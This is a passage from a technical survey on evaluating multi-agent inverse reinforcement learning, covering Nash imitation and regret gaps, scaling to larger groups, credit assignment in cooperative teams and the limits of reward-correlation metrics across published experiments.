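The Nash imitation gap can reveal a bad reward that NSS misses. Two drivers retrained on the swapped Chicken reward both always swerve, so each scores 0. Experts in the mixed equilibrium average −0.1, and random drivers average −2.5. The NSS is therefore 2.5/2.4 = 1.04, while the gap is 1.

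To estimate the gap in a large game, an evaluator can hold all but one of the retrained agents fixed, train a new policy for the remaining agent on the true reward, and record the improvement, repeating this for every agent. Apart from sampling error, the result is a lower bound on the true gap, because training may not find the best deviation. A small estimate is therefore convincing only if the same training method can find weaknesses in policies known to have them.

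### Why matching the experts isn't enough

In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) distinguish the value gap, which is how far the learners' returns fall short of the experts', from the regret gap, which is how much larger the learners' regret is than the experts'. A team can match the experts' behaviour exactly and still have a large regret gap. They study a mediator that recommends actions to the agents, as a navigation app does to drivers, but the same argument applies to separate policies.

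Suppose agent i switches to another policy φ while its partners keep their learned policies π̂₋ᵢ. With π^E for the experts' policies, its gain splits into three parts:

$$\begin{aligned}V_i(\phi,\hat\pi_{-i})-V_i(\hat\pi)=\;&\big[V_i(\phi,\hat\pi_{-i})-V_i(\phi,\pi^E_{-i})\big]\\&+\big[V_i(\phi,\pi^E_{-i})-V_i(\pi^E)\big]\\&+\big[V_i(\pi^E)-V_i(\hat\pi)\big]\end{aligned}$$

The last line is the value gap, which is small when imitation is good. The second line is the gain from the same switch against the experts, which is at most zero if they are in equilibrium. The first line is the difference between how the learned partners and the expert partners respond to the switch. Demonstrations may contain no information about this difference, because nobody deviated while the experts were playing.

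Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap can grow in proportion to the length of the episode even when the learners visit every state and take every joint action exactly as often as the experts. For example, suppose two agents follow a shared route for 50 steps and earn nothing. If agent 1 leaves the route at the first step, it can enter an area where it earns 1 on each remaining step unless agent 2 blocks it. The expert agent 2 would block it, so the expert agent 1 stays on the route. The learned agent 2 has never encountered this area and doesn't block. Learners and experts behave identically in every recorded episode, but the learned agent 1 could gain 49 by leaving the route.

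Practising in a simulator doesn't solve this. For the value gap, Tang and colleagues' guarantee for inverse reinforcement learning is better than their guarantee for behaviour cloning: the error grows with the number of steps H instead of with H². For the regret gap, both methods have the same bound, of order

$$\frac{\epsilon\,u\,H}{\beta}$$

where ε is the error in matching the experts, u is the most that a single wrong step can cost, and β is the share of time that the experts spend in their least visited state. With 10,000 joint states, as for two agents on a 10 by 10 grid, β is at most 0.0001, so the bound multiplies the error by at least 10,000. If the experts never visit some state, it guarantees nothing.

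Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger negative result in *Learning Equilibria from Data*. For any method that learns only from fixed demonstrations, there is a two-player zero-sum game in which the expected sum of the players' regrets is at least 1/(1 − γ), or 20 at γ = 0.95. The bound holds even with unlimited demonstrations and known transition probabilities. It also applies to recovering a reward and training new agents on it, because the combined procedure still produces policies from fixed demonstrations.

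But the theorem concerns the worst case. If the true reward is a simple function of distance, a network that learned it from visited states may also predict it correctly in unvisited ones, and retrained agents could then respond sensibly to deviations that the experts never faced. A cloned policy comes with no reward that could be used to work out a response. Estimating the gap would test whether a recovered reward generalises in this way.

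### Measurements since 2020

Several later studies measure distance from equilibrium directly, but for policies learned by imitation, not for agents retrained on a recovered reward. Freihaut and colleagues compared behaviour cloning with a method that can query the experts for their actions in any state it reaches. In a game where a deviating player reaches states missing from the demonstrations, the querying method closed the gap to equilibrium but cloning did not. Where the demonstrations covered those states, cloning could need less expert data than querying.

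In *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) tested larger games and a 3 by 3 grid on which two agents race to a goal. On the grid, cloning fitted the training data perfectly but left a gap when the policy treated the 72 joint states as unrelated. The gap went to zero when a neural network supplied the state features, which suggests that the policy had generalised to states outside the data. Hand-designed features based on the agents' relative positions did not close the gap.

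In Connect4, computing the exact gap is intractable, so Viano and colleagues used win rates against opponents of different strengths. The expert was a perfect solver, and the learned policy moved first, which is enough to force a win with perfect play. The table gives the share of games that the learned policy won:

| Opponent | Behaviour cloning | Cloning with expert queries |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response to the learned policy | 0.00 | 0.21 |
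| Solver with the least noise | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Solver with medium noise | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Solver with the most noise | 0.54 | 0.97 |

The same test would work for agents retrained on a recovered reward. It does not require computing an exact equilibrium, and using a range of opponents makes a policy less likely to pass only because one opponent fails to exploit it.

### When retraining misleads

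Even a perfect reward can fail the test if the new agents settle on a different equilibrium from the experts. Suppose the first expert in Chicken always goes straight and the second always swerves, and two new drivers trained on the true rewards reverse these roles. The first driver's NSS term is 1.5/3.5 = 0.43, the second's is 3.5/1.5 = 2.33, and the average is 1.38. Cross-play is even more misleading, because the first expert and the second new driver both go straight and crash every time. Of the three measures, only the Nash imitation gap, which is 0, correctly shows that the new drivers are at an equilibrium.

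As a control, the evaluator trains a second group of agents on the true reward, with the same algorithm and number of runs, and compares how often each group reaches each equilibrium.

The control group also shows how well the training algorithm can perform. In navigation, the agents that Jeon and colleagues retrained on decentralised MA-AIRL rewards scored −70.6, better than the experts' −77.1. The experts were trained with a different algorithm, so the improvement may come from the algorithm rather than the reward.

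Failures are ambiguous in the same way. The agents that scored −208.9 may have optimised a bad reward well or failed to optimise a good one. Estimating their regret under both the recovered reward and the true one would help distinguish these cases. If an agent could still gain a lot under the recovered reward, training was incomplete. If it could gain little under the recovered reward but a lot under the true one, the problem is the recovered reward. If it could gain little under either, the agents have probably found a poor equilibrium of the true game.

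New agents' success can also be misleading if they train in the environment the reward came from, because a reward that merely favours the experts' usual actions is good enough there. The decentralised rewards in Jeon and colleagues' test took the agent's own action as an input, so they could have scored highly in this way.

Changing the environment before retraining is a harder test. Freihaut and Ramponi recovered rewards for two agents on a 3 by 3 grid where every move succeeded, then computed policies for two altered grids. In one, moving up from certain squares worked only half the time, but cloned policies still did reasonably well. In the other, an obstacle blocked the middle of the grid, and one agent's cloned policy never reached its goal, which produced the largest possible Nash gap. The recovered rewards transferred better on that grid, especially with more samples. However, the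 method could sample any state and joint action, and the grid's nine squares are few enough to list.

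## What happens as agents, states and actions multiply

A game with two agents on nine squares is small enough to write out in full. A game can become too large for this if it has more agents, larger observations or continuous actions. Experiments often change several of these at once, but each causes a different difficulty.

Adding agents multiplies the number of joint actions. With five actions each, 3 agents have 125 joint actions, 8 have 390,625 and 16 have about 153 billion. If an agent's reward can depend on all the agents' actions, the reward for each joint action is a separate unknown in every state. The evidence grows much more slowly, because each agent's policy adds only four independent action frequencies per state, or 64 for all 16 agents.

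The reward network has more input to process when observations are larger, and an algorithm cannot sum over every action when actions are continuous. Both problems arise even with a single agent.

### One agent as a reference

Single-agent results provide a baseline for the multi-agent case. Garg and colleagues tested IQ-Learn in Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forwards. They correlated the total recovered reward in each episode with the total true reward. The Pearson correlation was 0.99 for IQ-Learn, 0.90 for GAIL (the single-agent predecessor of MA-GAIL) and 0.72 for SQIL, which assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's recorded steps and 0 to the learner's.

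These scores overstate how well the rewards were recovered. In the standard version of Hopper, the robot gets a bonus for every step it stays upright, and the episode ends when it falls. Longer episodes therefore have higher returns, so a recovered reward with the same positive value at every step would also correlate with those returns. This may be why GAIL scores 0.90 even though its discriminator becomes less informative as imitation improves.

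In other tasks, IQ-Learn's correlation was 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart, 0.92 for landing a spacecraft, 0.86 for a running robot and 0.67 for the video game Pong, which it learned from screen images. The Pong result suggests that larger observations make recovery harder, but it could also be explained by Pong's sparse rewards, which come only when somebody scores a point.

Later results don't show a simple decline with size. Li, Huang and Su (2025), in *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning*, combined IQ-Learn's objective with a learned model that predicts how a compressed version of the state will change. They correlated recovered and true rewards for four simulated robots:

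| Task | Numbers per observation | Numbers per action | PCC: IQ-Learn | PCC: with the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper Hop | 15 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Cheetah Run | 17 | 6 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Walker Run | 24 | 6 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Quadruped Run | 78 | 12 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Both methods did best on the task with the largest observations and actions. Li and colleagues also trained policies for a humanoid and a dog with 223 numbers per observation and 38 per action, but they report no reward correlations for either. They don't state whether the correlations compare single steps or whole episodes, so the 0.49 for Hopper Hop isn't comparable with the earlier 0.99 for Hopper. In Cheetah Run, the recovered rewards varied most where the true reward was high. Errors there matter a good deal because a skilled agent spends most of its time in that range.

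### Two players in a small game

The first extensions to several agents used games small enough for exact calculation. Freihaut and Ramponi trace them to a 2010 method by Natarajan and colleagues, which assumed that a central controller chose every agent's actions, so it did not have to address equilibrium.

*Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) measures recovery in a game where two people leave a room through different doors without colliding. Each has five actions and 25 unknown reward weights. The method models each player as reasoning at level 1 or level 2, without assuming an equilibrium. A level-1 player expects the other to accommodate its next move, and a level-2 player expects the other to be at level 1. The method uses 100 pairs of trajectories to infer each player's rewards, level and tendency to misjudge probabilities.

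The recovered rewards had an average PCC of 0.879 and an average SCC of 0.794 with the true rewards. The baseline, which inferred each player's reward separately and treated the other player's recorded path as known in advance, had an average PCC of 0.538. The paper reports an average SCC of 0.371 for the baseline, but the baseline's SCCs for the two players, 0.529 and 0.471, average 0.50.

The test favoured the new method because Tian and colleagues generated the demonstrations with the model of behaviour that the method assumes. The comparison therefore shows the effect of using the wrong model of behaviour more than the effect of adding a second player. Even with the right model, known transitions and a tiny grid, a straight-line fit to the recovered rewards would leave about 23% of the variance in the true rewards unexplained.

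### From 8 to 16 agents

Rover Tower involves much larger groups. Jeon and colleagues designed MA-DAAC for such tasks, mainly by changing the critic, the network that estimates returns while the policies train. In their versions of MA-GAIL and MA-AIRL, every agent has its own critic, which takes the observations and actions of the whole group as input. With N agents, there are N critics whose inputs each grow in proportion to N, so the total number of parameters grows roughly as N², much more slowly than the exponential growth that Jeon and colleagues describe.

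MA-DAAC's critic uses attention, a way of weighting inputs by their relevance. For agent i, it summarises the others as

$$x_i=\sum_{j\ne i} w_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad w_{ij}\propto\exp\big(k_j^\top q_i\big),$$

where v_j encodes agent j's observation and action. The learned vectors q_i and k_j determine how much agent j matters to agent i. A rover's critic can learn to give most of the weight to the tower guiding that rover and very little to the other towers. All agents share the networks that produce these weights, so the number of parameters grows only linearly.

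The critic helps the policies learn, but the recovered reward still comes from a discriminator of the same form as MA-AIRL's.

Jeon and colleagues' main tables report each method's true episode score minus MA-GAIL's, so they don't show when both scores fall together. Experts score between 131 and 136 points more than random agents. With 50 demonstrations, new agents trained on MA-DAAC's rewards scored 54.6 points more than those trained on MA-GAIL's in groups of 8, and 56.3 more in groups of 16. The lead stayed about the same because both methods' scores fell, with MA-DAAC's dropping from 102.5 to 77.3.

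Full scores in the appendix make it possible to place every method on the scale where random agents score 0 and experts score 1. These are the results after retraining with decentralised discriminators:

| Method | Demonstrations | 8 agents | 12 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA-GAIL | 50 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| MA-GAIL | 200 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| MA-AIRL | 50 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
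| MA-AIRL | 200 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| MA-DAAC | 50 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| MA-DAAC | 200 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

In Jeon and colleagues' experiments with 50 demonstrations, all three methods performed worse after retraining as the number of agents increased. With 100 or 200 demonstrations, every method did better with 12 agents than with 8, and with 200 demonstrations, MA-DAAC did about as well with 16 agents as with 8. Jeon and colleagues conclude that performance falls as the number of agents increases, but within this range, having more demonstrations largely made up for having more agents.

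With 200 demonstrations, the policies that MA-AIRL learned alongside its rewards matched the experts in groups of 8 (1.03) but fell short in groups of 16 (0.88). New agents trained on those rewards reached only 0.74 in groups of 8, so this is another case where the policies matched the experts even though the learned reward was imperfect.

### Why larger groups need more demonstrations

Jeon and colleagues attribute the decline to having fewer demonstrations per input dimension. Fifty episodes of 25 steps provide 1,250 joint steps regardless of the number of agents, but a centralised discriminator's input grows with each agent added. After retraining with 200 demonstrations, MA-DAAC's centralised version scored 0.61 with 8 agents, 0.10 with 12 and 0.07 with 16. MA-AIRL's centralised version did worse than random play at all three sizes.

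This explanation works less well for decentralised discriminators, which take only one agent's observation and action as input. For these, random pairing may be part of the reason. With four rovers and four towers, each rover meets a given tower in about 12 of 50 episodes, compared with about 6 when there are eight of each. If the expert towers use different messages for the same direction, the larger group has half as much data on each pair's conventions. With 200 demonstrations, even the larger group has about 25 episodes per pair.

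The pairing also limits what Rover Tower shows about large groups. Each rover needs information from one tower, and its destination doesn't depend on where the other rovers are going. A 16-agent game is therefore closer to eight separate two-agent games than to one task in which each agent's choices affect all the others. Success in Rover Tower doesn't show that a method could recover a reward that depends on what all 16 agents do.

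Decentralised discriminators would struggle with such a reward. Their small inputs let them scale, but the reward they produce can reflect only what one agent observes of the others. Suppose 16 drones should split evenly between two sites, and each drone sees only its nearest neighbours. A decentralised reward could reflect that drones starting in the north usually go to the northern site, but it could not distinguish an even split from a split of ten and six. If four of the northern drones were missing, it would still favour each remaining drone going to its usual site, although some of the southern drones should now go north.

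Jeon and colleagues leave two problems to future research: building a centralised discriminator that works for large groups, and learning rewards that are both scalable and robust to changes in the environment.

### From a list of actions to a continuous range

*MA-UITD* tested its method with both kinds of action, always with two agents. Each cell gives the PCC, then the SCC, on transitions from held-out episodes. The scores for continuous Gems are averages over the two agents.

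| Task and role | Discrete actions | Continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | 0.940, 0.942 | 0.828, 0.388 |
| Simple Push, adversary | 0.564, 0.372 | 0.339, 0.322 |
| Simple Push, good agent | 0.854, 0.554 | 0.717, 0.396 |
| Gems | 0.711, 0.321 | 0.653, 0.300 |

Every score is lower with continuous actions. However, each score is an average over only three training runs, and several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For example, the good agent's PCC in continuous Simple Push has a standard deviation of 0.219. The declines are clearest in Simple Spread and in the good agent's SCC.

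In Simple Spread, the SCC fell far more than the PCC. *MA-UITD* suggests that many transitions have similar rewards, so small errors can reverse their order. Suppose 85% of transitions have nearly equal true rewards, which the recovered reward orders at random, and the other 15% have lower rewards, which it orders perfectly. The SCC would then be 1 − 0.85³ = 0.39, but the PCC could still be high because most of the variance comes from the 15%. An agent that has nearly reached its landmark might need the correct order among the similar rewards to settle in the right place, but an agent far away wouldn't.

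However, the continuous action space may not have caused the decline, because other things changed too. For Simple Spread and Simple Push, a different algorithm trained the continuous-action experts. In Simple Spread, the number of reward features also rose from 6 to 64. The training loss changed from the ordinary likelihood to a contrastive loss that tends to undervalue common actions. The mix of situations may also differ. The discrete test episodes in Simple Spread averaged fewer than ten steps, and if the continuous episodes were longer, more of their steps would be near the landmarks, where rewards are similar.

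The comparison is fairest in Gems, because the same algorithm trained both sets of experts and the number of features changed only from 10 to 16. The PCC fell by 0.06, well within the variation between runs, but the learned policies' average return rose from 2.95 to 3.98, above the experts' 3.34. A controlled test would use one set of continuous-action demonstrations, round the actions to a coarse grid for the discrete version, and leave everything else unchanged.

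These tasks also provide little evidence about agents with many joints. The learned policy scores 256 candidate actions and chooses among them. In Gems, an action is a movement in the plane, so 256 candidates allow about 16 values along each axis. Covering a humanoid's 24 action dimensions equally densely would take 16²⁴, or about 10²⁹, candidates. Adding agents adds far fewer candidates, because each agent scores only its own actions against an average over the others. Sixteen agents would need 16 sets of 256 candidates rather than 256¹⁶ combinations.

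### How many samples a guarantee requires

A theoretical guarantee can't rely on the reward being simple. Freihaut and Ramponi prove how many samples are enough to recover the feasible reward set when the experts follow a Nash equilibrium without randomising. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number is

$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\,|\mathcal S|\,\prod_{i=1}^{N}|\mathcal A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\epsilon^2}.$$

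|𝒮| is the number of states, |𝒜_i| is the number of agent i's actions, R_max is the largest reward, and ε is the largest Nash imitation gap the analyst will accept. The product of the |𝒜_i| is the number of joint actions. At γ = 0.95, with R_max = 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives about 144,000 samples for each state and joint action. With five actions per agent, the total per state is about 18 million samples for three agents and 2 × 10¹⁶ for 16 agents.

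The number of states usually grows as well. On a 10 by 10 grid, adding an agent with five actions multiplies the number of states by 100 and the number of joint actions by 5, so the bound increases 500-fold.

For two players in a logit equilibrium, the bound has an extra factor of 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the lowest probability with which either player takes any action. Halving that probability multiplies the bound by 16. Noisy play makes rewards easier to tell apart, but the analyst still has to estimate the probabilities of rare actions, which gets harder as the experts become more rational.

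Both results assume that the analyst can query a simulator in any state with any joint action, and that the queries are spread evenly. Recorded demonstrations don't allow this. The bounds give a number of samples that is enough for any game of a given size, but a particular game may need fewer. Jeon and colleagues' 200 demonstrations contained only 5,000 joint steps, yet new agents in groups of 16 came within 13% of the experts on the normalised scale. The networks could generalise across states, and each rover depended mainly on one tower. A method that exploits such structure can need far fewer samples than the bound, but it loses the guarantee if the structure isn't there.

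### Replacing the other agents with their distribution

Mean-field methods instead rely on agents being interchangeable, so that an agent's reward can depend on how many of the others take each action, regardless of which ones do. Fifteen other agents with five actions each have about 30.5 billion joint actions but only 3,876 possible sets of counts. In a very large population, the method replaces the counts with proportions, so the description no longer grows as agents are added.

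The simplification in mean-field reinforcement learning requires similar agents, so Jeon and colleagues did not use it for their tasks, which include agents with different roles. In Rover Tower, for example, a rover has to follow the messages from its own tower, and it couldn't work out where to go from the proportions of messages sent by all eight towers.

Using proportions doesn't solve the identification problem either. Suppose 60% of commuters take the motorway every day and 40% take a side road. Their choices show how attractive the two roads are at that level of traffic, but not how attractive they would be if 80% took the motorway. A single commuter has practically no effect on the traffic, so adding any function of the overall split to everyone's reward doesn't change their choices, even over many days.

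A reward recovered by a mean-field method can correlate highly with the true reward at the usual population distribution even if it gets the effect of crowding wrong or leaves it out, because differences between individual states can account for the whole correlation. An evaluator should therefore compare the two rewards at several population distributions, including some that the experts never produced.

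### Large groups and measured rewards

Among the experiments described so far, Yu and colleagues' cooperative navigation has the most agents, three, of any with a published correlation between each agent's recovered and true rewards. Nyanhongo and colleagues' drone battle had ten drones and a ship, but the methods inferred one reward for the whole team. For groups of 8 to 16 agents, the evidence is retraining scores from Jeon and colleagues, who published no table of correlations for Rover Tower. The tests with continuous actions and a measured reward have two agents, and those with 78 numbers per observation have one agent.

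Existing methods could fill this gap for Rover Tower. The simulator supplies the true reward at every step, so an evaluator with the trained reward networks could score them against it on the same transitions. Each agent would need its own score, because an average can stay high when some agents' rewards are recovered badly. In a group of 16, if the recovered rewards for two agents were uncorrelated with the true ones, an average PCC of 0.90 would fall only to about 0.79, which is higher than several of the scores published for two agents.

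## Difficulties of cooperative teams

Scoring each agent's recovered reward separately is harder when the agents work as a team. If they share one reward, their behaviour may not show which agent earned it. Their behaviour can also depend on messages and on beliefs about teammates, which recorded actions only partly reveal.

### Shared credit

*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes credit assignment as the problem of telling agents' contributions apart when only a shared team reward is available. In inverse reinforcement learning, the analyst has less information, because even the shared reward is hidden and must be inferred from behaviour.

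Suppose two agents each go to one of two landmarks. The team earns 1 for covering the left landmark and 3 for covering the right one. In every demonstration, agent 1 goes left and agent 2 goes right. The table gives three rewards for agent 1 that fit this division of labour. "Own contribution" is the team reward minus what agent 2 would have earned alone.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Team reward | Own contribution | Liking for the left |
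|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Left, left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, right | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, left | 4 | 3 | 0 |

When agent 2 goes right, agent 1 earns exactly 1 more by going left under all three rewards, so a logit model predicts the same choices and the same rate of mistakes for agent 1 under each. The first two rewards differ only by a function of agent 2's action, so they also lead to the same choices if agent 2 goes left, but their PCC is only 0.67. The liking for the left has a PCC of −0.41 with the team reward. If agent 2 went left, this liking would keep agent 1 on the left too, and the team would earn 1 instead of 4.

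Credit is also ambiguous when an environment rewards agents individually but the experts train on the total. A team reward of 4 points could be split as 1 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2, or as 2 each, and experts who maximise the sum would behave identically. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) points out that individual rewards can always be added up into a team reward, but can't be recovered from it. For experts trained this way, a fair evaluation compares the recovered reward with the team total, because their behaviour doesn't depend on the split.

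### Factorised values in StarCraft teams

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a squad of units fights a computer-controlled enemy squad, and each unit acts on what it can see nearby. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the team's reward at each step as the health that enemy units lose, plus 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning. A unit that draws enemy fire while its teammates shoot adds nothing directly to this reward, although the team might lose without it.

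*Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2023) extends IQ-Learn to teams by dividing the team's value among its agents. In this method, MIFQ, each agent learns values for its own observations and actions, and these values imply a local reward, as they do in IQ-Learn.

One mixing network combines the local rewards into a team reward, and another combines the local state values into a team value. A third network sets the mixing weights from the full state of the game. The weights are never negative, so raising one agent's local reward cannot lower the team reward.

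That restriction keeps the training problem convex in the local values, but it excludes some team rewards. In the two-landmark example, going left must increase agent 1's local reward if agent 2 goes right and decrease it if agent 2 goes left. If agent 1 can't see agent 2's choice in time, no local reward can do both. MIFQ can represent such coordination only through what agents observe before they act.

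The mixing weights don't necessarily measure credit either. Bui and colleagues prove that if both mixing networks compute the same weighted sum, training is equivalent to fitting each agent independently. The local rewards are therefore the same whether agent 1's weight equals agent 2's or is ten times as large.

The experiments used an updated version of the challenge with random starting positions and team compositions, and 4,096 expert episodes per task. The table gives win rates in per cent for the game's three factions, with 5 or 10 units on each side:

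| Task | Expert | Behaviour cloning | Independent IQ-Learn | MA-GAIL | MIFQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 units | 87 | 20 | 25 | 41 | 63 |
| Protoss, 10 units | 90 | 5 | 16 | 30 | 62 |
| Terran, 5 units | 82 | 13 | 22 | 13 | 58 |
| Terran, 10 units | 82 | 5 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| Zerg, 5 units | 74 | 10 | 17 | 19 | 49 |
| Zerg, 10 units | 76 | 5 | 16 | 33 | 51 |

MIFQ won far more often than independent learning, and it did about as well with ten units as with five. But Bui and colleagues report only win rates and returns, which measure the learned policies and not the local rewards that MIFQ outputs for each agent. They could have compared the combined reward with the game's formula at every step. That test would need to score damage separately, because the 200 points for a win could dominate a PCC. StarCraft has no true local rewards to compare with the learned ones, so an evaluator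 would have to test those by retraining.

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, come closer to testing the rewards themselves. An expert unit and a learner fight a stronger enemy together, and the learner has to infer the expert's reward as they fight. Policies trained on the inferred rewards had an average return of 18.87, compared with 19.01 for policies trained on the true reward.

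This is weak evidence of recovery. Both units have the same reward in this task, and the learner can observe its own, so it receives values of the reward it is supposed to infer. The methods' returns also barely differ, since the worst one still averaged 17.56. Mao and colleagues don't compare the inferred reward functions with the true one.

### Do teammates' recovered rewards agree?

If an evaluator knows that agents share a reward but the inverse method does not assume it, comparing the agents' recovered rewards is an easy check. Yu and colleagues (2019) found high agreement between the rewards MA-AIRL recovered for teammates, though they don't report the figure. Haynam and colleagues expect MAMQL's rewards to become nearly identical in a purely cooperative task. In the Simple Spread maps in *MA-UITD*, however, MAMQL's rewards differed markedly between two agents with the same role, while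 MA-UITD's were nearly identical.

Disagreement limits how accurate the rewards can be, even when nobody can measure the true one. Write ρ₁₂ for the PCC between two agents' recovered rewards, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ for their PCCs with the shared true reward on the same data. Then

$$\min(\rho_1,\rho_2)\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho_{12}}{2}}$$

The Pearson correlation coefficient (PCC) is the cosine of the angle between two mean-centered reward vectors. Whatever the angle between the two recovered rewards, the true reward must be at least half that angle away from one of them. If the recovered rewards are uncorrelated, they are 90° apart, so at least one has a PCC of 0.71 or less with the true reward. If they correlate at −0.5, they are 120° apart, and at least one has a PCC of 0.5 or less.

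However, a low PCC between two rewards does not necessarily mean that either is bad. In the two-landmark example, each agent's own contribution is a valid reward for that agent, yet the two contributions correlate at only 0.33. MAMQL's maps might also differ because the method shaped the two rewards differently.

Agreement between the agents' rewards is weaker evidence, because two rewards can be wrong in the same way. If both depend only on the distance between landmarks, they agree perfectly but are useless to the agents. A method's design can also make agreement more likely. MA-UITD's agents share one network of reward features, which has six outputs in the discrete version of Simple Spread, so the two agents' rewards can differ only in how they weight those six features. MA-AIRL's agents had separate reward networks, so the architecture contributed less to the agreement that Yu and colleagues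 found.

Repeated training runs would make the check more informative. If agent 1's reward varies as much between runs as it differs from agent 2's, the disagreement reflects unstable training more than a difference between the agents.

### Several equilibria in one dataset

A team can have more than one stable way of playing, and demonstrations may mix them. In the Gems demonstrations in *MA-UITD*, half the episodes are fully cooperative and half are fully competitive. Both ways of playing make sense under the same reward. The shared purple gem gives each agent a reward of 6 and a private gem gives only 1, but an agent gains nothing by waiting at the purple gem if its partner doesn't come.

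Mixed data can therefore help to identify the reward. Cooperative episodes alone would show that the purple gem is attractive, but they would say little about what a private gem is worth. The difficulty is for methods that assume a single equilibrium, as MA-AIRL does. These are the shares of gems that the learned policies collected, with the standard deviation across three training runs:

| Source of the behaviour | Purple gems (%) | Private gems (%) |
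|---|---|---|
| Experts | 50 | 50 |
| MA-AIRL | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| MAMQL | 50.9 ± 10.7 | 49.1 ± 10.7 |
| MA-UITD | 44.8 ± 1.4 | 55.2 ± 1.4 |

MAMQL and MA-UITD learned one policy per agent, with no label for the kind of episode. If each agent had chosen a gem by coin toss at the start and kept to it, both would have chosen the purple one in 25% of episodes. The observed shares of 45% and 51% suggest that the agents adjusted to each other's movements.

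The shares leave out episodes in which nobody collected anything. If every episode ended with exactly one gem collected, the average return per agent in an episode would be 6 for a purple gem and 0.5 for a private gem, which rewards only one agent. Given its shares, MA-UITD would then have an average return of 2.96, and its actual return was 2.95. MAMQL would have an average return of 3.30, but its actual return was 2.59, which suggests that about a fifth of its episodes ran out of time.

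The shares also do not measure how accurately a method recovers the reward. MAMQL came closest to the experts' mixture on average, but its recovered reward barely correlated with the true one.

### MAMQL's own experiments

Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL on three tasks in 2025, with much more favourable results. In their original version of Gems, two agents collect gems on a grid for 45 moves. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare onion soup, and each gets a reward of 10 whenever either delivers a soup. In the third task, four cars cross an intersection, and each gets 2 for reaching its destination and −4 for a collision.

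The table gives the average true return of each method's policies over 1,000 episodes. "Joint IQ-Learn" gives each agent's value function the actions of all agents as input but, unlike MAMQL, does not average over them.

| Method | Gems | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| Behaviour cloning | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| Independent IQ-Learn | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
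| Joint IQ-Learn | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |

The two figures for behaviour cloning in Gems are one for each agent. The two agents' returns were equal under every other method. Haynam and colleagues define the return as a sum over agents, but the intersection scores look like averages per car, because four successful cars would total 8.

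The effect of shared credit is clearest in Overcooked, where a delivery requires a long sequence of steps by both cooks. Methods that treat each cook separately almost never achieved one. In Gems, joint IQ-Learn's agents pursued only purple gems, while MAMQL's agents also picked up private gems on the way. MAMQL needed 13,000 training episodes in Gems, 4,000 in Overcooked and 10,000 at the intersection, compared with 31,000 to 45,000 for joint IQ-Learn and 100,000 for MA-AIRL.

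Haynam and colleagues measured reward recovery using the mean squared error between true and recovered rewards during training. They report that MAMQL's reward error was 3 to 300 times lower than the baselines', and that its behavioural error, which measures how far the learned policy's actions diverge from the expert's, was 20 to 66 times lower.

Mean squared error is a poor measure of recovery because it depends on the scale of the reward. Tripling the true reward leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged, but produces four times the error of a reward that is zero everywhere. In tasks where most steps earn nothing, a reward that stays near zero has a low error without conveying anything about the goal. MAMQL could therefore have had a low error in 2025 for the same kind of reward that had a PCC near zero in 2026. The two versions of Gems differ too much to confirm this, but a correlation for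 the 2025 rewards would help settle it.

The true reward for Gems is also uncertain. Haynam and colleagues gave the experts an extra training reward for approaching purple gems. Unless that bonus was potential-based shaping, the experts may have been optimising a different reward from the one the paper treats as true.

### A speaker that can't see the effect of its message

In the cooperative communication task, the target's colour never changes during an episode, so a reward based only on the speaker's observation is the same whatever message the speaker sends. MA-AIRL trains the speaker on this reward plus a bonus for randomness. Only the bonus depends on the messages, so the speaker learns to send random ones. According to Jeon and colleagues, the listener then does badly too, because its observations contain those messages.

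Giving the listener its own discriminator doesn't help. Suppose the expert speaker sends 1 for red, 2 for green and 3 for blue, and a learned speaker swaps 1 and 2. If the colours are equally common, each message appears as often as in the demonstrations. A listener that follows the experts' code then goes to green when the target is red and to red when the target is green, even though each agent's own observations match the experts'.

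A centralised discriminator can detect the swap. The speaker's message becomes part of the listener's next observation, and message 1 never follows a green target in the demonstrations. The discriminator can therefore penalise the wrong code without taking the speaker's action as an input. But centralised discriminators learned slowly in large groups, which Jeon and colleagues attribute to high variance in training.

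The alternative is to keep separate discriminators and add each agent's action to its discriminator's input. In Jeon and colleagues' retraining test, MA-AIRL did better this way than with a centralised discriminator. But the recovered reward function then rewards the speaker for following the experts' code, not for the listener reaching the target. While the speaker keeps sending the right message, its recovered reward stays constant, although the true reward rises as the listener approaches the target. A recovered reward can therefore score well in retraining but correlate poorly with the true reward at individual steps.

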